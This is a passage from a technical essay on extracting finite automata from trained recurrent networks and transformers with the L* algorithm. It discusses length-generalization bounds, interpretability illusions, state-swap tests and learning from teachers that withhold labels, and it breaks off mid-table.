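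The lemma also implies that these transformers can't recognize Parity, because any automaton for Parity must keep returning to its "even" state and so can't be loop-free. If L* returns the Parity automaton from such a transformer, we know without another query that the automaton gives a different answer from the network on some string. The same is true of (01)*, whose automaton alternates between two states. Of the seven Tomita languages, only 1 and 7 have loop-free automata. Henry and colleagues extend the result to transformers with heads that look only at nearby symbols. Such heads can check the alternation in (01)*, but C₀ is even larger for these transformers.

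Training sets contain random samples, so Henry and colleagues also prove a version for networks that match the target on enough random strings. The number of strings it requires is inversely proportional to the probability of at least C successes in K trials, where K is the maximum training length and each trial succeeds with probability 1/|Σ|. With two symbols and C = 10, this probability is 1/1,024 at K = 10 and 0.59 at K = 20, so doubling the maximum length cuts the required number of strings by a factor of about 600. In their experiments with ordinary training, transformers also needed far fewer examples when the strings were longer.

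This second guarantee covers only uniformly random strings, so a network can satisfy it and still be wrong on rare patterns.

### Whether anyone can compute the bound

Anyone who could calculate the bound C for a network could, in principle, replace the equivalence query, L*'s main difficulty, with membership queries on every string of up to C symbols. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound exists for a class of languages exactly when a program can decide whether any two descriptions in the class define the same language.

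*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) shows that no computable length generalization bound exists for C-RASP programs that nest counting operations two or more deep, or for the transformers equivalent to them. The proof turns any polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution. With a computable bound, we could test the program on every string up to that length to find out whether the equation has such a solution. No algorithm can do this for all polynomial equations, by the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem.

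| Class of languages | Length of string that is enough | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| Automata with at most n states | 2n − 2 | Chen and colleagues |
| C-RASP, counting one level deep | proportional to the square of the largest constant allowed | Chen and colleagues |
| C-RASP without subtraction, equivalent to fixed-precision transformers | exponential in the size of the program | Yang and colleagues |
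| C-RASP, counting two or more levels deep | no computable bound | Yang and colleagues |

The exponential bound in the third row is tight, so in the worst case at least one string must be exponentially long. But Zetzsche and colleagues show that the necessary strings have short descriptions if we write repetitions as powers, such as a¹⁰⁰⁰ for a thousand a's. Random strings hardly ever contain long repetitions, so a counterexample search that also tries short strings with one block repeated many times could find errors that random sampling misses.

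These results mean that a finite set of membership queries determines the network's labels only on the strings queried. To determine its whole language, we must also know a bound on the network's complexity and query every string the bound requires, including strings with impossible beginnings. L* queries far fewer strings and chooses them based on the automaton it is building, which may be much simpler than the network.

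### New patterns at familiar lengths

A network can handle longer strings and still fail on unfamiliar arrangements of symbols. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They studied transformers trained to predict the next step in sequences generated by a known automaton, including taxi routes through New York City, where the states are locations and the symbols are turns.

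Their measures apply the Myhill-Nerode theorem to routes. A model should allow the same continuations after two routes to the same place, and distinguish between routes to different places. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn but did much worse on these measures. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from a model's outputs contained streets that could not physically exist.

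Models trained on efficient routes then failed on detours, because efficient routes seldom contain them. A model trained on random walks did better, which matches the earlier finding that training has to use every transition of the target. These were 2024 models, mostly small ones trained for the purpose, so the results provide little evidence about how much current large models get wrong. But they show that a model can predict the next symbol accurately even when its set of states is incoherent.

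A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examined how such models adapt to new tasks. In the board game Othello, the models tended to treat different positions as the same if they allowed the same legal next moves. L* makes the same mistake while its table has only short suffixes, but adding longer ones can correct it. Training a model to predict one move at a time does less to make it distinguish such positions.

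Arithmetic offers a simpler example of a missed pattern. According to Papazov and colleagues, the Neural GPU, a 2015 network, handled random binary problems up to 100 times longer than its training examples, but in later tests it failed on long carries and symmetric inputs. Random problems almost never contain a long carry. A carry passes through a column only if exactly one of the two digits is 1, which happens half the time, so the chance that a carry passes through 50 given columns is less than one in 10¹⁵.

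Papazov and colleagues therefore also tested their controllers on numbers made of a single repeated digit, such as 999…9, in every combination of digits. The controllers passed at up to 5,000 digits for addition and 1,000 for multiplication. Their training examples were short, but each step depended only on the current symbol and the controller's state. A long carry repeats a step the controller has already learned, so a string can contain a new pattern without requiring any new step.

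### Holding out lengths and holding out patterns

To test whether a network follows its rule on longer strings, researchers train it on short strings and test it on longer ones of the same kinds. A failure shows roughly where the extracted automaton stops describing the network. Success at 10,000 symbols shows that the network follows the rule on the strings tested and is unlikely to lose it gradually at shorter lengths, but it doesn't prove that the rule holds at 100,000.

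A recurrent network's state vectors can be used to prove that it follows an extracted automaton on strings of any length. If short strings reach only a finite set of vectors, and every symbol leads from each of them to a vector in the set, longer strings cannot produce a new vector. This argument requires the vectors to match exactly. Van Rossem and Saxe merged vectors that were only very close, and small differences could in principle grow over many steps.

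To test a pattern, we remove it from the training data at every length and then test strings that contain it, at lengths the training data covers. For (01)*, we could train on labelled random strings that don't contain 11. These strings still show that any string starting with 1 is rejected, as in 10 and 100, and that a continuation starting with 0 gets the same label after 01 as it does on its own. A network that treats 01 as a return to the start state should therefore reject 011, although no training string contained two 1s in a row.

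If networks from several seeds reject 011 and every other held-out string, they have extended the dead state to a transition absent from their training data. That would support using L*'s answer for this transition as evidence about the target. It would not support doing the same for networks trained only on accepted strings, because their training data contains no examples of a dead state to extend.

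Each result is also specific to the pattern removed. Lengths have a natural order, so errors that grow between 50 and 100 symbols suggest more errors at 200, but success on 11 does not predict success on 00. Querying 01 repeated fifty times and followed by a 1 combines the two tests. A network that rejects 011 but accepts this longer string applies the rule to the new pattern in a short string but not at the new length.

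## Whether matching answers show a matching internal mechanism

A network can correctly label every string we try, familiar or not, and still compute the labels very differently from the automaton L* extracts. For example, one way to recognize (01)* is to track the current state (start, waiting or dead) while reading. Another is to look at the whole string at once and accept it if it is empty, or if it starts with 0, ends with 1 and never has two equal symbols in a row. The second method has no waiting or dead state, yet the two agree on every string.

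L* cannot distinguish between two machines that label every string the same way, because the smallest automaton for a language depends only on those labels. For example, a four-state automaton could count 1s modulo 4 and accept when the remainder is 1 or 3. It recognizes Parity just as the two-state automaton does, and L* returns a two-state automaton for both.

Even when a recurrent network agrees with the automaton on every label, the state vectors that correspond to one automaton state may have nothing else in common. Matching labels therefore don't establish the stronger claim that the automaton describes how the network's state changes as it processes input.

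### When noise forces a network to have states

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that correct answers sometimes imply a matching internal organization. If a recurrent network performs a finite-state computation robustly, meaning that it stays correct when noise disturbs its state vector, it must organize its state space to mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation.

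To see why noise matters, suppose that at every step, including the start, noise can move the state vector by up to ε in any direction, and that the network's labels are still always correct. Let each automaton state's region be the set of all vectors that the network can reach, with any such noise, after strings that lead to that state.

- Every region has some thickness. If the network computes the vector x, noise can turn it into any vector within ε of x, so the region contains all of those.
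- The regions of two different states cannot overlap. Some suffix gets different labels from the two states. If a vector belonged to both regions, the network could read that suffix from there without further noise and give only one label, which would be wrong for one of the states.

The argument also limits how many states a network can have. Suppose a network has a single unit whose value lies between −1 and 1, and ε is 0.1. Each region then contains an interval of width 0.2, and at most 11 such intervals fit, even if noise can push the value slightly past the ends. The number of states is finite for any bounded state space, so the network can recognize only regular languages.

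Casey concluded, as a corollary, that recurrent neural networks can robustly recognize only regular languages. The published proof of the corollary was technically incorrect because it relied on the theorem's proof, which was more general than the theorem as stated. Casey addressed this in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, by Maass and Orponen, shows that the same limit holds for a wide range of analog models and that arbitrarily small noise is enough to impose it.

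The argument above requires noise with a maximum size. Gaussian noise has no maximum, and Maass and Sontag show in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions cannot recognize arbitrary regular languages* that recurrent networks with such noise cannot recognize many regular languages. Intuitively, each step has a small chance of moving the vector into the wrong region, and this risk accumulates over a long string.

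Trained networks may not meet Casey's condition. They normally run without noise, apart from tiny rounding errors, and correct labels without noise don't show that the networks would still label strings correctly with it. There is some reason to expect them to tolerate noise on strings like those in training, because training can pull the vectors of equivalent prefixes together, as it did in van Rossem and Saxe's Parity networks.

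That reason doesn't apply to states that only off-distribution strings reach. If a network trains only on the accepted strings of (01)*, no training string produces the vectors that follow 1, 00 or 11. Nothing in the data pulls these vectors together or moves them away from the boundary between "accept" and "reject". L* returns the same dead state whether they lie deep inside a rejecting region or so close to the boundary that a slight disturbance would change the label.

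We can partly check the condition by adding random noise to the state vector after every symbol and recording how much noise it takes to change the labels. We should measure this separately for prefixes that training covered and prefixes it did not. Suppose it takes a hundred times as much noise to change the labels after 01 as it does to change the labels after 11. Because the argument applies to two states at a time, it would still separate the start state from the waiting state, but it would give little support for the dead state.

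### How a finite description can be an illusion

Kolen (1994) warned in *Fool's Gold* that finite automata extracted from recurrent networks by grouping nearby state vectors can be illusory. Automata theory treats two internal states as the same only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and nearby states may not. In systems that are *sensitive to initial conditions*, small differences between states grow exponentially.

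Kolen's main example is a network with three units and no input. At each step it computes a new state from the old one, and it outputs A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, all the points gave output B. They first lay on both sides of the output boundary at the seventh step, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the full range the network reaches. An extraction method that treated the ball as a single state would miss this split.

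One of his simpler systems can be worked by hand. It doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result. The output is A if x is below 1/3, B if x is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if x is above 2/3. Here are two runs from nearly equal starting points:

| Step | First run | Output | Second run | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | A | 0.101 | A |
| 1 | 0.200 | A | 0.202 | A |
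| 2 | 0.400 | B | 0.404 | B |
| 3 | 0.800 | C | 0.808 | C |
| 4 | 0.600 | B | 0.616 | B |
| 5 | 0.200 | A | 0.232 | A |
| 6 | 0.400 | B | 0.464 | B |
| 7 | 0.800 | C | 0.928 | C |
| 8 | 0.600 | B | 0.856 | C |

The first eight outputs agree, but the ninth differs. Starting the runs closer together only delays the disagreement, since halving the initial difference adds only one matching output.

The table also shows how a deterministic system can look random. In the first run, output B is followed by C at step 2 and by A at step 4. If we treat B as one state, it has two possible successors. The method of Omlin and Giles sets each transition from a single sample vector, so it would record one successor and ignore the other. The result would look like a proper automaton but would be wrong for half of the numbers between 1/3 and 2/3.

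Kolen's second argument uses coarse measurements of a turning wheel. An observer notes at regular intervals whether a dot on the wheel is on the left or the right. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. Together, the sequences from wheels of many speeds form a context-free language, which no finite automaton recognizes. If the observer divides the circle into three parts instead, the sequences form a context-sensitive language, which belongs to a more complex class. The wheel is the same in both cases, so Kolen concludes that the researcher's choices determine what kind of machine a system appears to be.

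L* avoids most of the first problem because it compares prefixes by their labels, not their state vectors. A weaker version remains because, if two prefixes first get different labels after seven more symbols, L* may treat them as one state until its table contains a suffix that long.

The second problem depends on who divides the outputs. An acceptor already divides its outputs into "accept" and "reject", and L* uses that division. For a language model, the analyst creates the division by choosing a threshold, so Kolen's objection applies.

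Kolen makes an exception for people who train a network only to obtain an automaton and then discard the network, who need not care about its internal dynamics. This exception fits the target reading, which can succeed even if nothing inside the network resembles the automaton.

### Clusters that training did not create

Researchers have also taken clusters of state vectors as evidence that a network learned an automaton. *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) showed that clusters can appear without training. Kolen ran small recurrent networks with random weights on strings of up to eight symbols from the Reber grammar, a standard test language. The state vectors clustered by the last two symbols, which determine the automaton's state in this grammar. The clusters therefore matched the states of an automaton that the networks had never learned.

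Each update usually shrinks the space of state vectors, so older symbols have less influence with every further update. The most recent symbols determine roughly where the vector lies.

The same effect could easily mislead us about (01)*. On words of this language and their prefixes, the last symbol identifies the state, since a 0 leads to waiting and a 1 leads back to the start. An untrained network that clusters its vectors by recent symbols would therefore appear to have both live states. Those clusters are no evidence that it has a dead state. The string 0101 leads to the start state and 1101 to the dead state, but both end in the same three symbols, so the network needs a memory of the first symbol to distinguish them.

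### Automata built from labels and from state vectors

The method of Weiss and colleagues produces one automaton from labels and another from regions of the state vectors, so we can compare the two directly. The table shows the results for the 40 networks that learned their ten-state targets poorly. The fidelity ranges cover time limits from 50 to 1,000 seconds and three sets of strings: the training set, random words of 10 symbols, and random words of 1,000 symbols.

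| Networks | Fidelity, built from labels | Fidelity, built from state vectors | States after 1,000 seconds (labels / vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, hidden size 50 | 0.84–0.90 | 0.65–0.67 | 810 / 162 |
| LSTM, hidden size 100 | 0.77–0.83 | 0.61–0.62 | 728 / 309 |
| GRU, hidden size 50 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.68–0.70 | 830 / 353 |
| GRU, hidden size 100 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.61–0.63 | 780 / 517 |

The automaton that L* built from labels matched the networks much better in every group, and only that automaton improved noticeably with more time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that L* does better because it looks further ahead. It compares prefixes on a growing list of suffixes, while the other automaton is based only on each region's immediate label and next transitions.

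They also mention that the method may be biased, because it refines the regions only when it finds no counterexample to L*'s automaton and so corrects the second automaton less. That automaton's low fidelity shows that these regions describe the network badly, but a better division of the state space might still exist.

A separate comparison on well-trained networks avoids this bias. Weiss and colleagues grouped 5,000 state vectors from each network with k-means clustering, tried seven numbers of clusters between 1 and 31, and kept the automaton that best matched the network. LSTMs with a hidden size of 100 and five-state targets over three letters had an average test accuracy of 1.00, but the automata from clustering had an average fidelity of only 0.82 on words of ten symbols and 0.81 on longer words and the training strings. L*'s automata had a fidelity of 1.00 on the same networks. For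 GRUs of the same size with the same targets, clustering also reached 1.00.

Weiss and colleagues do not explain the difference between LSTMs and GRUs. The GRUs may keep the vectors for each automaton state close together, and the LSTMs may scatter them. L* would return the same automaton either way, because the labels are the same.

### Transformers that skip the states

Transformers are even less likely to follow an automaton step by step. An automaton needs 100 steps to read 100 symbols, while a transformer processes them all in a few layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a *shortcut* as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string.

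One shortcut treats each symbol as an action on states. In Parity, a 1 means "switch" and a 0 means "stay". For the string 1011, a network can combine the first two symbols into "switch" and the last two into "stay", then combine those two results into "switch". The number of 1s is therefore odd, and the calculation took two rounds instead of four steps. A string of 100 symbols needs seven rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate every finite automaton in this way.

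Many automata have shortcuts that need the same number of layers however long the input is. For Parity, one layer is enough. Attention adds up the 1s, and the rest of the layer works out whether the total is odd. This network uses a count that the two-state automaton does not have.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind. The researchers do not claim that the networks use exactly the shortcuts in their proofs, although some attention patterns matched them.

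The Parity networks made more mistakes when the share of 1s moved away from the 50% used in training, as we would expect if they were counting 1s and those counts were rare in training. In random strings of 100 symbols, the number of 1s is between 40 and 60 about 95% of the time and almost never reaches 80. LSTMs made no mistakes on the same tests.

L* could easily miss this weakness, because the five strings it uses to build the Parity automaton contain at most two 1s. These networks gave an answer after every symbol, so small counts were common in training. The extracted automaton does not count 1s, so it would not reveal a problem at 80 of them, though someone who knew the network's mechanism could predict the failure.

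Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that even networks trained on the same data can use different mechanisms. They trained language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and report the order after each one. To see which activations mattered, they changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, restored some of the original activations and checked whether the original answer returned. They also trained simple classifiers to read the current order from the activations.

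Each model used one of two mechanisms. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements into longer and longer blocks, much like the first shortcut above. Others first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, then used a similar block method to find the rest of the answer. The researchers found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. The order of the training data alone could determine which mechanism a model learned.

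Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then failed abruptly, but those that only combined blocks tended to stay accurate on longer sequences. Suppose we took one model of each kind, trained on three objects, and had it accept a sequence when the objects end in their original order. The smallest automaton for this task has six states, one for each order. If L* and its equivalence check used only lengths that both models handle, L* would return the same six states for both, although the models use different mechanisms and fail at different lengths.

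Those models were trained for the task, but large general models also have trouble with it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models, including closed frontier ones, on four levels of difficulty. None robustly solved the third level, "soluble" state tracking, for which shortcuts with a fixed number of layers exist in theory.

### Simplified models that differ outside the training distribution

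An extracted automaton is one kind of simplified model of a network. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested other kinds in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, either by replacing each vector with the centre of its cluster or by keeping only a few of its dimensions.

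The simplified model with four dimensions made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the network handles unfamiliar structures.

Another simplification, in which the researchers forced the second layer to attend to a single position, had the opposite effect. The simplified model matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. In a more extreme case from Adriaensen and Maene's experiments, L* extracted the exact Parity automaton from two transformers that failed at Parity on long strings.

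Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification may keep only the features that vary most in the data used to build it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a network that still identified an easy feature perfectly when only two dimensions were kept, but did no better than chance on a hard feature, which needed at least four dimensions.

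This explanation applies less directly to L*, whose queries include unfamiliar beginnings such as 11. But the queries are short, so L* can also miss features that matter only in long strings.

### Replacing one internal state with another

Transplanting internal states tests the mechanism more directly. A researcher runs the network on one prefix, replaces its state with the state from another prefix, and then continues the input. If the automaton treats the two prefixes as equivalent, the network's later labels should not change.

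Replacing a recurrent acceptor's state vector with the one from a second prefix gives us no information that we couldn't get from ordinary membership queries. The state vector is all that the network carries forward, so after the swap it gives exactly the labels that would follow the second prefix. To learn about the internal organization, we could instead insert the average of the vectors from many prefixes that share an automaton state. If the labels stay correct, the average works as a representative of that state. If they don't, the vectors may have little in common except the labels that follow.

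When a state in a transformer is swapped for one from another sequence, later positions can still attend to the earlier symbols. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) therefore calls a state *Markovian* if the network continues as though it had read the other sequence, since the state then contained everything relevant, and *anti-Markovian* if the network's output is unaffected by the swap.

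Swaps between equivalent prefixes cannot distinguish these cases, because the labels stay the same in both. The test must also include swaps between prefixes in different automaton states. After such a swap, the labels should change to those of the donor, the prefix that supplied the new state.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) ran a related test on small transformers trained on sequences from a process with four hidden states, each of which produced visible symbols with certain probabilities. X grouped the transformers' activations into four clusters, swapped activations between sequences, and compared how much the predictions changed when the replacement came from the same cluster and when it came from a different one.

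The difference, measured as KL divergence (zero for identical predictions), was 0.227 when the symbols revealed the hidden state clearly, 0.072 when they revealed it less clearly and 0.002 when they revealed very little. The clusters therefore had a real effect on the output in the clearest setting. But clusters from an untrained transformer recovered the process's transition probabilities almost as well as clusters from the trained one, with errors of 0.120 and 0.114. As in Kolen's random networks, much of the apparent structure existed before training.

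X's experiment used clusters instead of L*'s states, measured only the prediction at the swapped position, and tested only sequences from the training distribution. To examine a dead state, we would need to follow the later labels and include off-distribution prefixes. The table lists suitable swaps for a transformer trained only on accepted strings of (01)*, assuming it labels every string correctly. The last column shows what should happen if the network stores the automaton's states.

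| Prefix read | Donor prefix | Automaton states | Symbols read next | Label without swap | Label after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 01 | start, start | 01 | accept | accept |
| 0101 | 010 | start, waiting | 1 | reject | accept |
| 1101 | 1001 | dead, dead | 01 | reject | reject |
| 1101 | 0101 | dead, start | 01 | reject | accept |
| 0101 | 1101 | start, dead | 01 | accept | reject |

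*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) cautions that replacing a whole activation may transfer several properties at once. For example, a donor of a different length could change a label because it carries information about position. The last three rows therefore use prefixes of equal length. The first two rows cannot, since (01)* has only one live prefix of each length. A language with more live prefixes of each length would give a cleaner test.

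A transformer that checks for repeated symbols anywhere in the string would fail the fourth row. After the swap, it could still attend to the 11 at the beginning of 1101, so it would keep rejecting. All its ordinary labels would be correct, and L* would correctly include a dead state in an automaton for its language, but the network would have no stored state corresponding to that dead state.

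## What changes when the network's unsupported answers are withheld or marked

L* needs a label for every string it queries, and a network always supplies one, even where training gave it no basis for an answer. The person running the extraction can withhold the labels of off-distribution strings, so that L* receives "don't know" instead, or pass on every label and then mark the parts of the automaton that depend on unsupported ones.

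### Learning from a teacher that may not know

Query learning has long allowed for teachers that cannot answer every query. *Randomly Fallible Teachers* models this by tossing a coin once for each string to decide whether the teacher will always answer "I don't know" to it. Gaps in training data are less scattered. If no training string starts with 1, the labels of all strings that start with 1 are missing, so the learner cannot use one to infer another.

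*Learning Finite-State Machines from Inexperienced Teachers* (Grinchtein and Leucker, 2006) adapts L* to systems with parts that nobody has specified or can observe. *Inferring Network Invariants Automatically* (Grinchtein, Leucker and Piterman, 2006) applies automata learning to networks of identical programs running in parallel, not neural networks. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher* (Moeller, Wiener and colleagues, 2023) covers the case of a teacher that has only a finite number of tests. All this work is about modelling or checking software, but the algorithms would accept a neural network as the teacher.

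In *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026), the teacher accepts some strings, rejects others and answers "don't care" to the rest. The learner looks for the smallest automaton that agrees with the teacher on the accepted and rejected strings, and the automaton may label the rest either way. The learner replaces the equivalence query with a *validity query*, which it uses to find a string that the teacher accepts and the automaton rejects, or the reverse.

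Suppose a network trained on the accepted strings of (01)* has learned them perfectly, and we pass on its labels only for strings that can begin a word of the language. After five queries, the observation table looks like this:

| Prefix | Followed by nothing |
|---|---|
| empty | accept |
| 0 | reject |
| 1 | don't know |
| 00 | don't know |
| 01 | accept |

The learner has found two states and must determine where the prefixes 1 and 00 lead. It can fill the blank entry for each prefix with "accept" or "reject", and the four combinations give exactly the four two-state automata that fit the labelled prefixes. A validity query cannot distinguish these automata, because they differ only on strings whose labels we withhold. Adding suffixes leaves both rows blank, because every continuation of 1 or 00 is also off-distribution.

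All four of the smallest automata accept 11, so they are all wrong if the network rejects it. The correct three-state automaton also fits the table, but a learner that searches for a smallest automaton never returns it.

Other gaps cause less trouble. In an example from Laumen and colleagues, the teacher accepts strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, rejects strings of odd length, and allows either answer for the rest. At one point two automata with two states fit the answers, and the learner proposes the wrong one. The teacher can label bb, a string on which the two differ, and returns it as a counterexample, which rules out the wrong automaton. The result has two states, whereas an automaton for the accepted strings alone needs four.

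### What the missing labels cost

With complete labels, L* sorts prefixes into states by checking whether their rows are equal. Blanks break this method because a row whose only entry is blank could match both a row with "accept" and a row with "reject", which cannot match each other. The learner has to choose which row to match it with, and that choice restricts how other prefixes can be grouped, because two prefixes in the same state must still share a state after the same symbol is appended to both.

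Deciding whether an automaton with k states can fit the answers is NP-hard, even when the accepted and rejected strings each form a regular language. Researchers therefore use a *constraint solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of logical conditions. Grinchtein and Leucker note that their method is as efficient as L* when the teacher answers every query, so the extra computation comes only from unanswered queries.

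*Automata Learning with an Incomplete Teacher* (Laumen, 2025), a seminar talk about the paper by Moeller and colleagues, explains how their algorithm uses the solver. The algorithm creates a true-or-false variable for every cell of the observation table and fixes the values of those the teacher has answered. The solver must then fill the blanks so that every one-symbol extension has the same row as some prefix in S, and no two prefixes in S have the same row. If it succeeds, the filled table gives an automaton. If it fails, S needs another prefix, but the failure doesn't identify which one, so the algorithm copies the table for each candidate and tries them all.

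According to Laumen, the mean learning time rose from 0.12 seconds for automata with five states to 11 seconds for eight and 1,498 seconds for eleven. The mean number of tables on the waiting list rose from about 9 to 933.

Laumen and colleagues avoid the copies by storing the answers in a tree. Two prefixes must lead to different states if some suffix gets "accept" after one and "reject" after the other. The algorithm looks for such pairs, then uses the solver to search for an automaton with n states that fits the tree. It raises n only when no such automaton exists.

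The new algorithm solved 1,805 of 1,900 test problems within 200 seconds, compared with 1,073 for the algorithm of Moeller and colleagues. The problems were built from random automata with 4 to 23 states. For each one, the teacher had labels for 20 random binary strings of 30 symbols and all their prefixes, at most 601 strings, and answered "don't care" for any other string. Of the 95 problems with 23 states, the new algorithm solved 54 and the older one solved 4. The solver took over 95% of the running time on most problems.

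These problems closely resemble extracting an automaton from a network when we pass on its labels only for training strings and their prefixes. But they are small compared with some extractions in earlier sections, such as the 134-state automaton for email addresses over 38 symbols, so solvers may still be too slow for irregular networks.

Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot (2026), in *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher*, keep a single table and let the solver choose which prefixes to use as states. On a version of the same benchmark, with a ten-minute limit, their program solved 98% of the problems in an average of 6 seconds, compared with 96% in 24 seconds for Moeller and colleagues' program. But the faster method no longer guarantees the smallest automaton. In one of their examples, the same table yields a two-state or a three-state automaton depending on how the solver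 fills the blanks.

Missing labels also make counterexamples take more queries to process. With complete labels, a binary search finds a useful suffix in a number of queries that grows with the logarithm of the counterexample's length. Stan and colleagues show that when some labels are missing, the number can grow with the length itself.

Stan and colleagues describe a 2009 method that avoids the solver by treating "don't know" as a third label and running L* as usual. The resulting automaton is unique and has a third kind of state, which means "don't know". In the example above, it has three states: start, waiting and a "don't know" state in place of the dead state.

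The drawback of withholding labels is that the automaton must also reproduce the rule for withholding them. Suppose a network labels every string correctly for (01)* and we withhold every label beyond 32 symbols. The three-label automaton must then track length, which takes 33 states for live prefixes, 32 for dead ones and one for "don't know", or 66 in total. Finding the smallest two-label automaton that agrees with the remaining labels is still a hard problem.

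### Choosing which labels to withhold

The strictest rule gives L* the network's labels only for training strings and their labelled prefixes. If the network fits its training data perfectly, L* could get the same answers from the training set, and the network would contribute nothing. A useful rule also has to pass on labels for unseen strings where the network's generalization has support, and withhold the rest.

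A length limit is the easiest rule to apply. If the training strings have at most 32 symbols, we answer "don't know" for anything longer. Two automata with at most 17 states that agree on every string of up to 32 symbols are equivalent, by the 2n − 2 bound from the earlier section on unfamiliar strings. So if the smallest automaton that fits all the permitted labels has 17 states or fewer, the labels still determine a single language among automata with at most 17 states.

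But a length limit doesn't withhold answers on short strings with unfamiliar patterns. In the run on (01)* with complete labels, L* queried strings of at most four symbols, so a limit of 32 would let through all 11 off-distribution answers. The limit also wouldn't change the extracted Parity machine, which L* can build from strings of at most two symbols. It can also withhold correct answers, as it would for van Rossem and Saxe's network, which was right on strings a thousand times longer than those in training.

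A rule based on possible beginnings allows an answer only if some training string could start with the query. This targets the dead state directly, but "could" needs a definition. Requiring the query to occur as a prefix in the training set is too strict. There are 1,048,576 binary strings of 20 symbols, so 10,000 random training strings contain fewer than 1% of them as prefixes, although the rest are just as ordinary.

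If "could" means that some word in the target language starts with the prefix, the rule is circular for anyone trying to find the target. The prefixes that can begin a word of (01)* are exactly those that do not reach its dead state, so anyone who can apply the rule already knows where the dead state is. The rule can also be too lenient, since 12 opening brackets can begin a balanced string even if no training string is nested more than 11 deep.

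A compromise is to learn the possible beginnings from short patterns in the data, for example by allowing only pairs of neighbouring symbols that occur in training. This works for `(01)*`, whose words start with `0` and contain only the pairs `01` and `10`. It fails for balanced brackets because all four pairs occur in training, so `)` is allowed as a beginning even though no balanced string starts with it.

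The most flexible rule fits a probability model to the training strings and withholds labels for strings that are improbable under it. The probability of the whole string is a poor measure because it shrinks with length. A typical random string of 28 symbols over three letters has a probability of about one in 23 trillion. Taking the geometric mean over symbols corrects for length but can hide a single very improbable symbol. If each of 32 symbols has a probability of 0.5, the mean is 0.5, and lowering one of them to 0.001 only reduces the mean to 0.41.

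Looking at the least probable symbol is therefore safer. This resembles the threshold construction for language models, except that a symbol below the threshold leads to "don't know" instead of "reject". The probability model can also make mistakes. Weiss and colleagues' bracket model gave a probability of at least 0.01 to the symbol that made [([a]] impossible to complete, so a threshold of 0.01 would not have marked this string "don't know".

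We could also train several networks with different seeds and keep a label only when they all agree. This removes labels that depend on the seed, but not errors that all the networks share. The three transformers trained only on strings of 1s all missed the dead state, so an agreement rule would have kept their wrong labels.

The network's own confidence is a less reliable guide to which answers are unsupported. When every training label is "accept", training rewards the network for being confident in that answer, and it may be just as confident on a string unlike any in its training data. Similarly, when the teacher is a large language model that answers membership queries in words, allowing it to reply "unsure" helps only if it does so on strings it would otherwise get wrong.

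### Undefined continuations in language models

A model that predicts the next symbol has some gaps for mathematical reasons. Let P(u) be the probability that generation produces the prefix u. The probability that symbol b comes next is P(ub)/P(u). If P(u) is zero, this ratio is 0/0, so the probability of each symbol after u is undefined.

The final step of most networks gives every symbol a positive probability. Some symbols get zero probability when the user restricts generation, for example by allowing only symbols above a minimum probability or only those a grammar permits. A *probabilistic automaton*, which attaches probabilities to its transitions, can then leave out the transitions that generation never uses.

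Take the invented model of (01)* that illustrated the threshold earlier, which gives small probabilities to an opening 1 (0.03) and to a second 0 (0.015). If we allow only options with a probability of at least 0.05 and rescale the rest, the probabilistic automaton has two states:

- from the start state, a 0 with probability 0.62 or stopping with probability 0.38;
- from the waiting state, a 1 with probability 1.

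The automaton has no dead state and no arrow for an opening 1 or a second 0, so it leaves open whether the model rejects strings with either one. The threshold construction would add a dead state and treat those strings as rejected by the model.

The automaton still depends on which restriction we choose. If we allowed the two most probable options instead, a second 0 would remain possible, with a probability of about 0.015, and the automaton would need to describe what follows it. The gaps also apply only to text that the restricted model generates. If a user puts 11 in the prompt, the network will still predict a next symbol, even though the automaton leaves that prefix undefined.

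### Marking each transition by its support

We can also extract the automaton from all the labels, withholding none, and then run it on the training strings to count how often they use each transition. For 10,000 strings of 32 symbols, this takes only 320,000 steps and no further queries to the network.

The table shows the result for the correct three-state automaton for (01)* after training on copies of a single accepted string of 32 symbols. Each transition is determined by a row of the observation table, and the last column gives the two labels in that row. The prefix 1 represents the dead state.

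| From | Symbol | To | Uses per training string | Labels from the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | waiting | 16 | 0, 01 |
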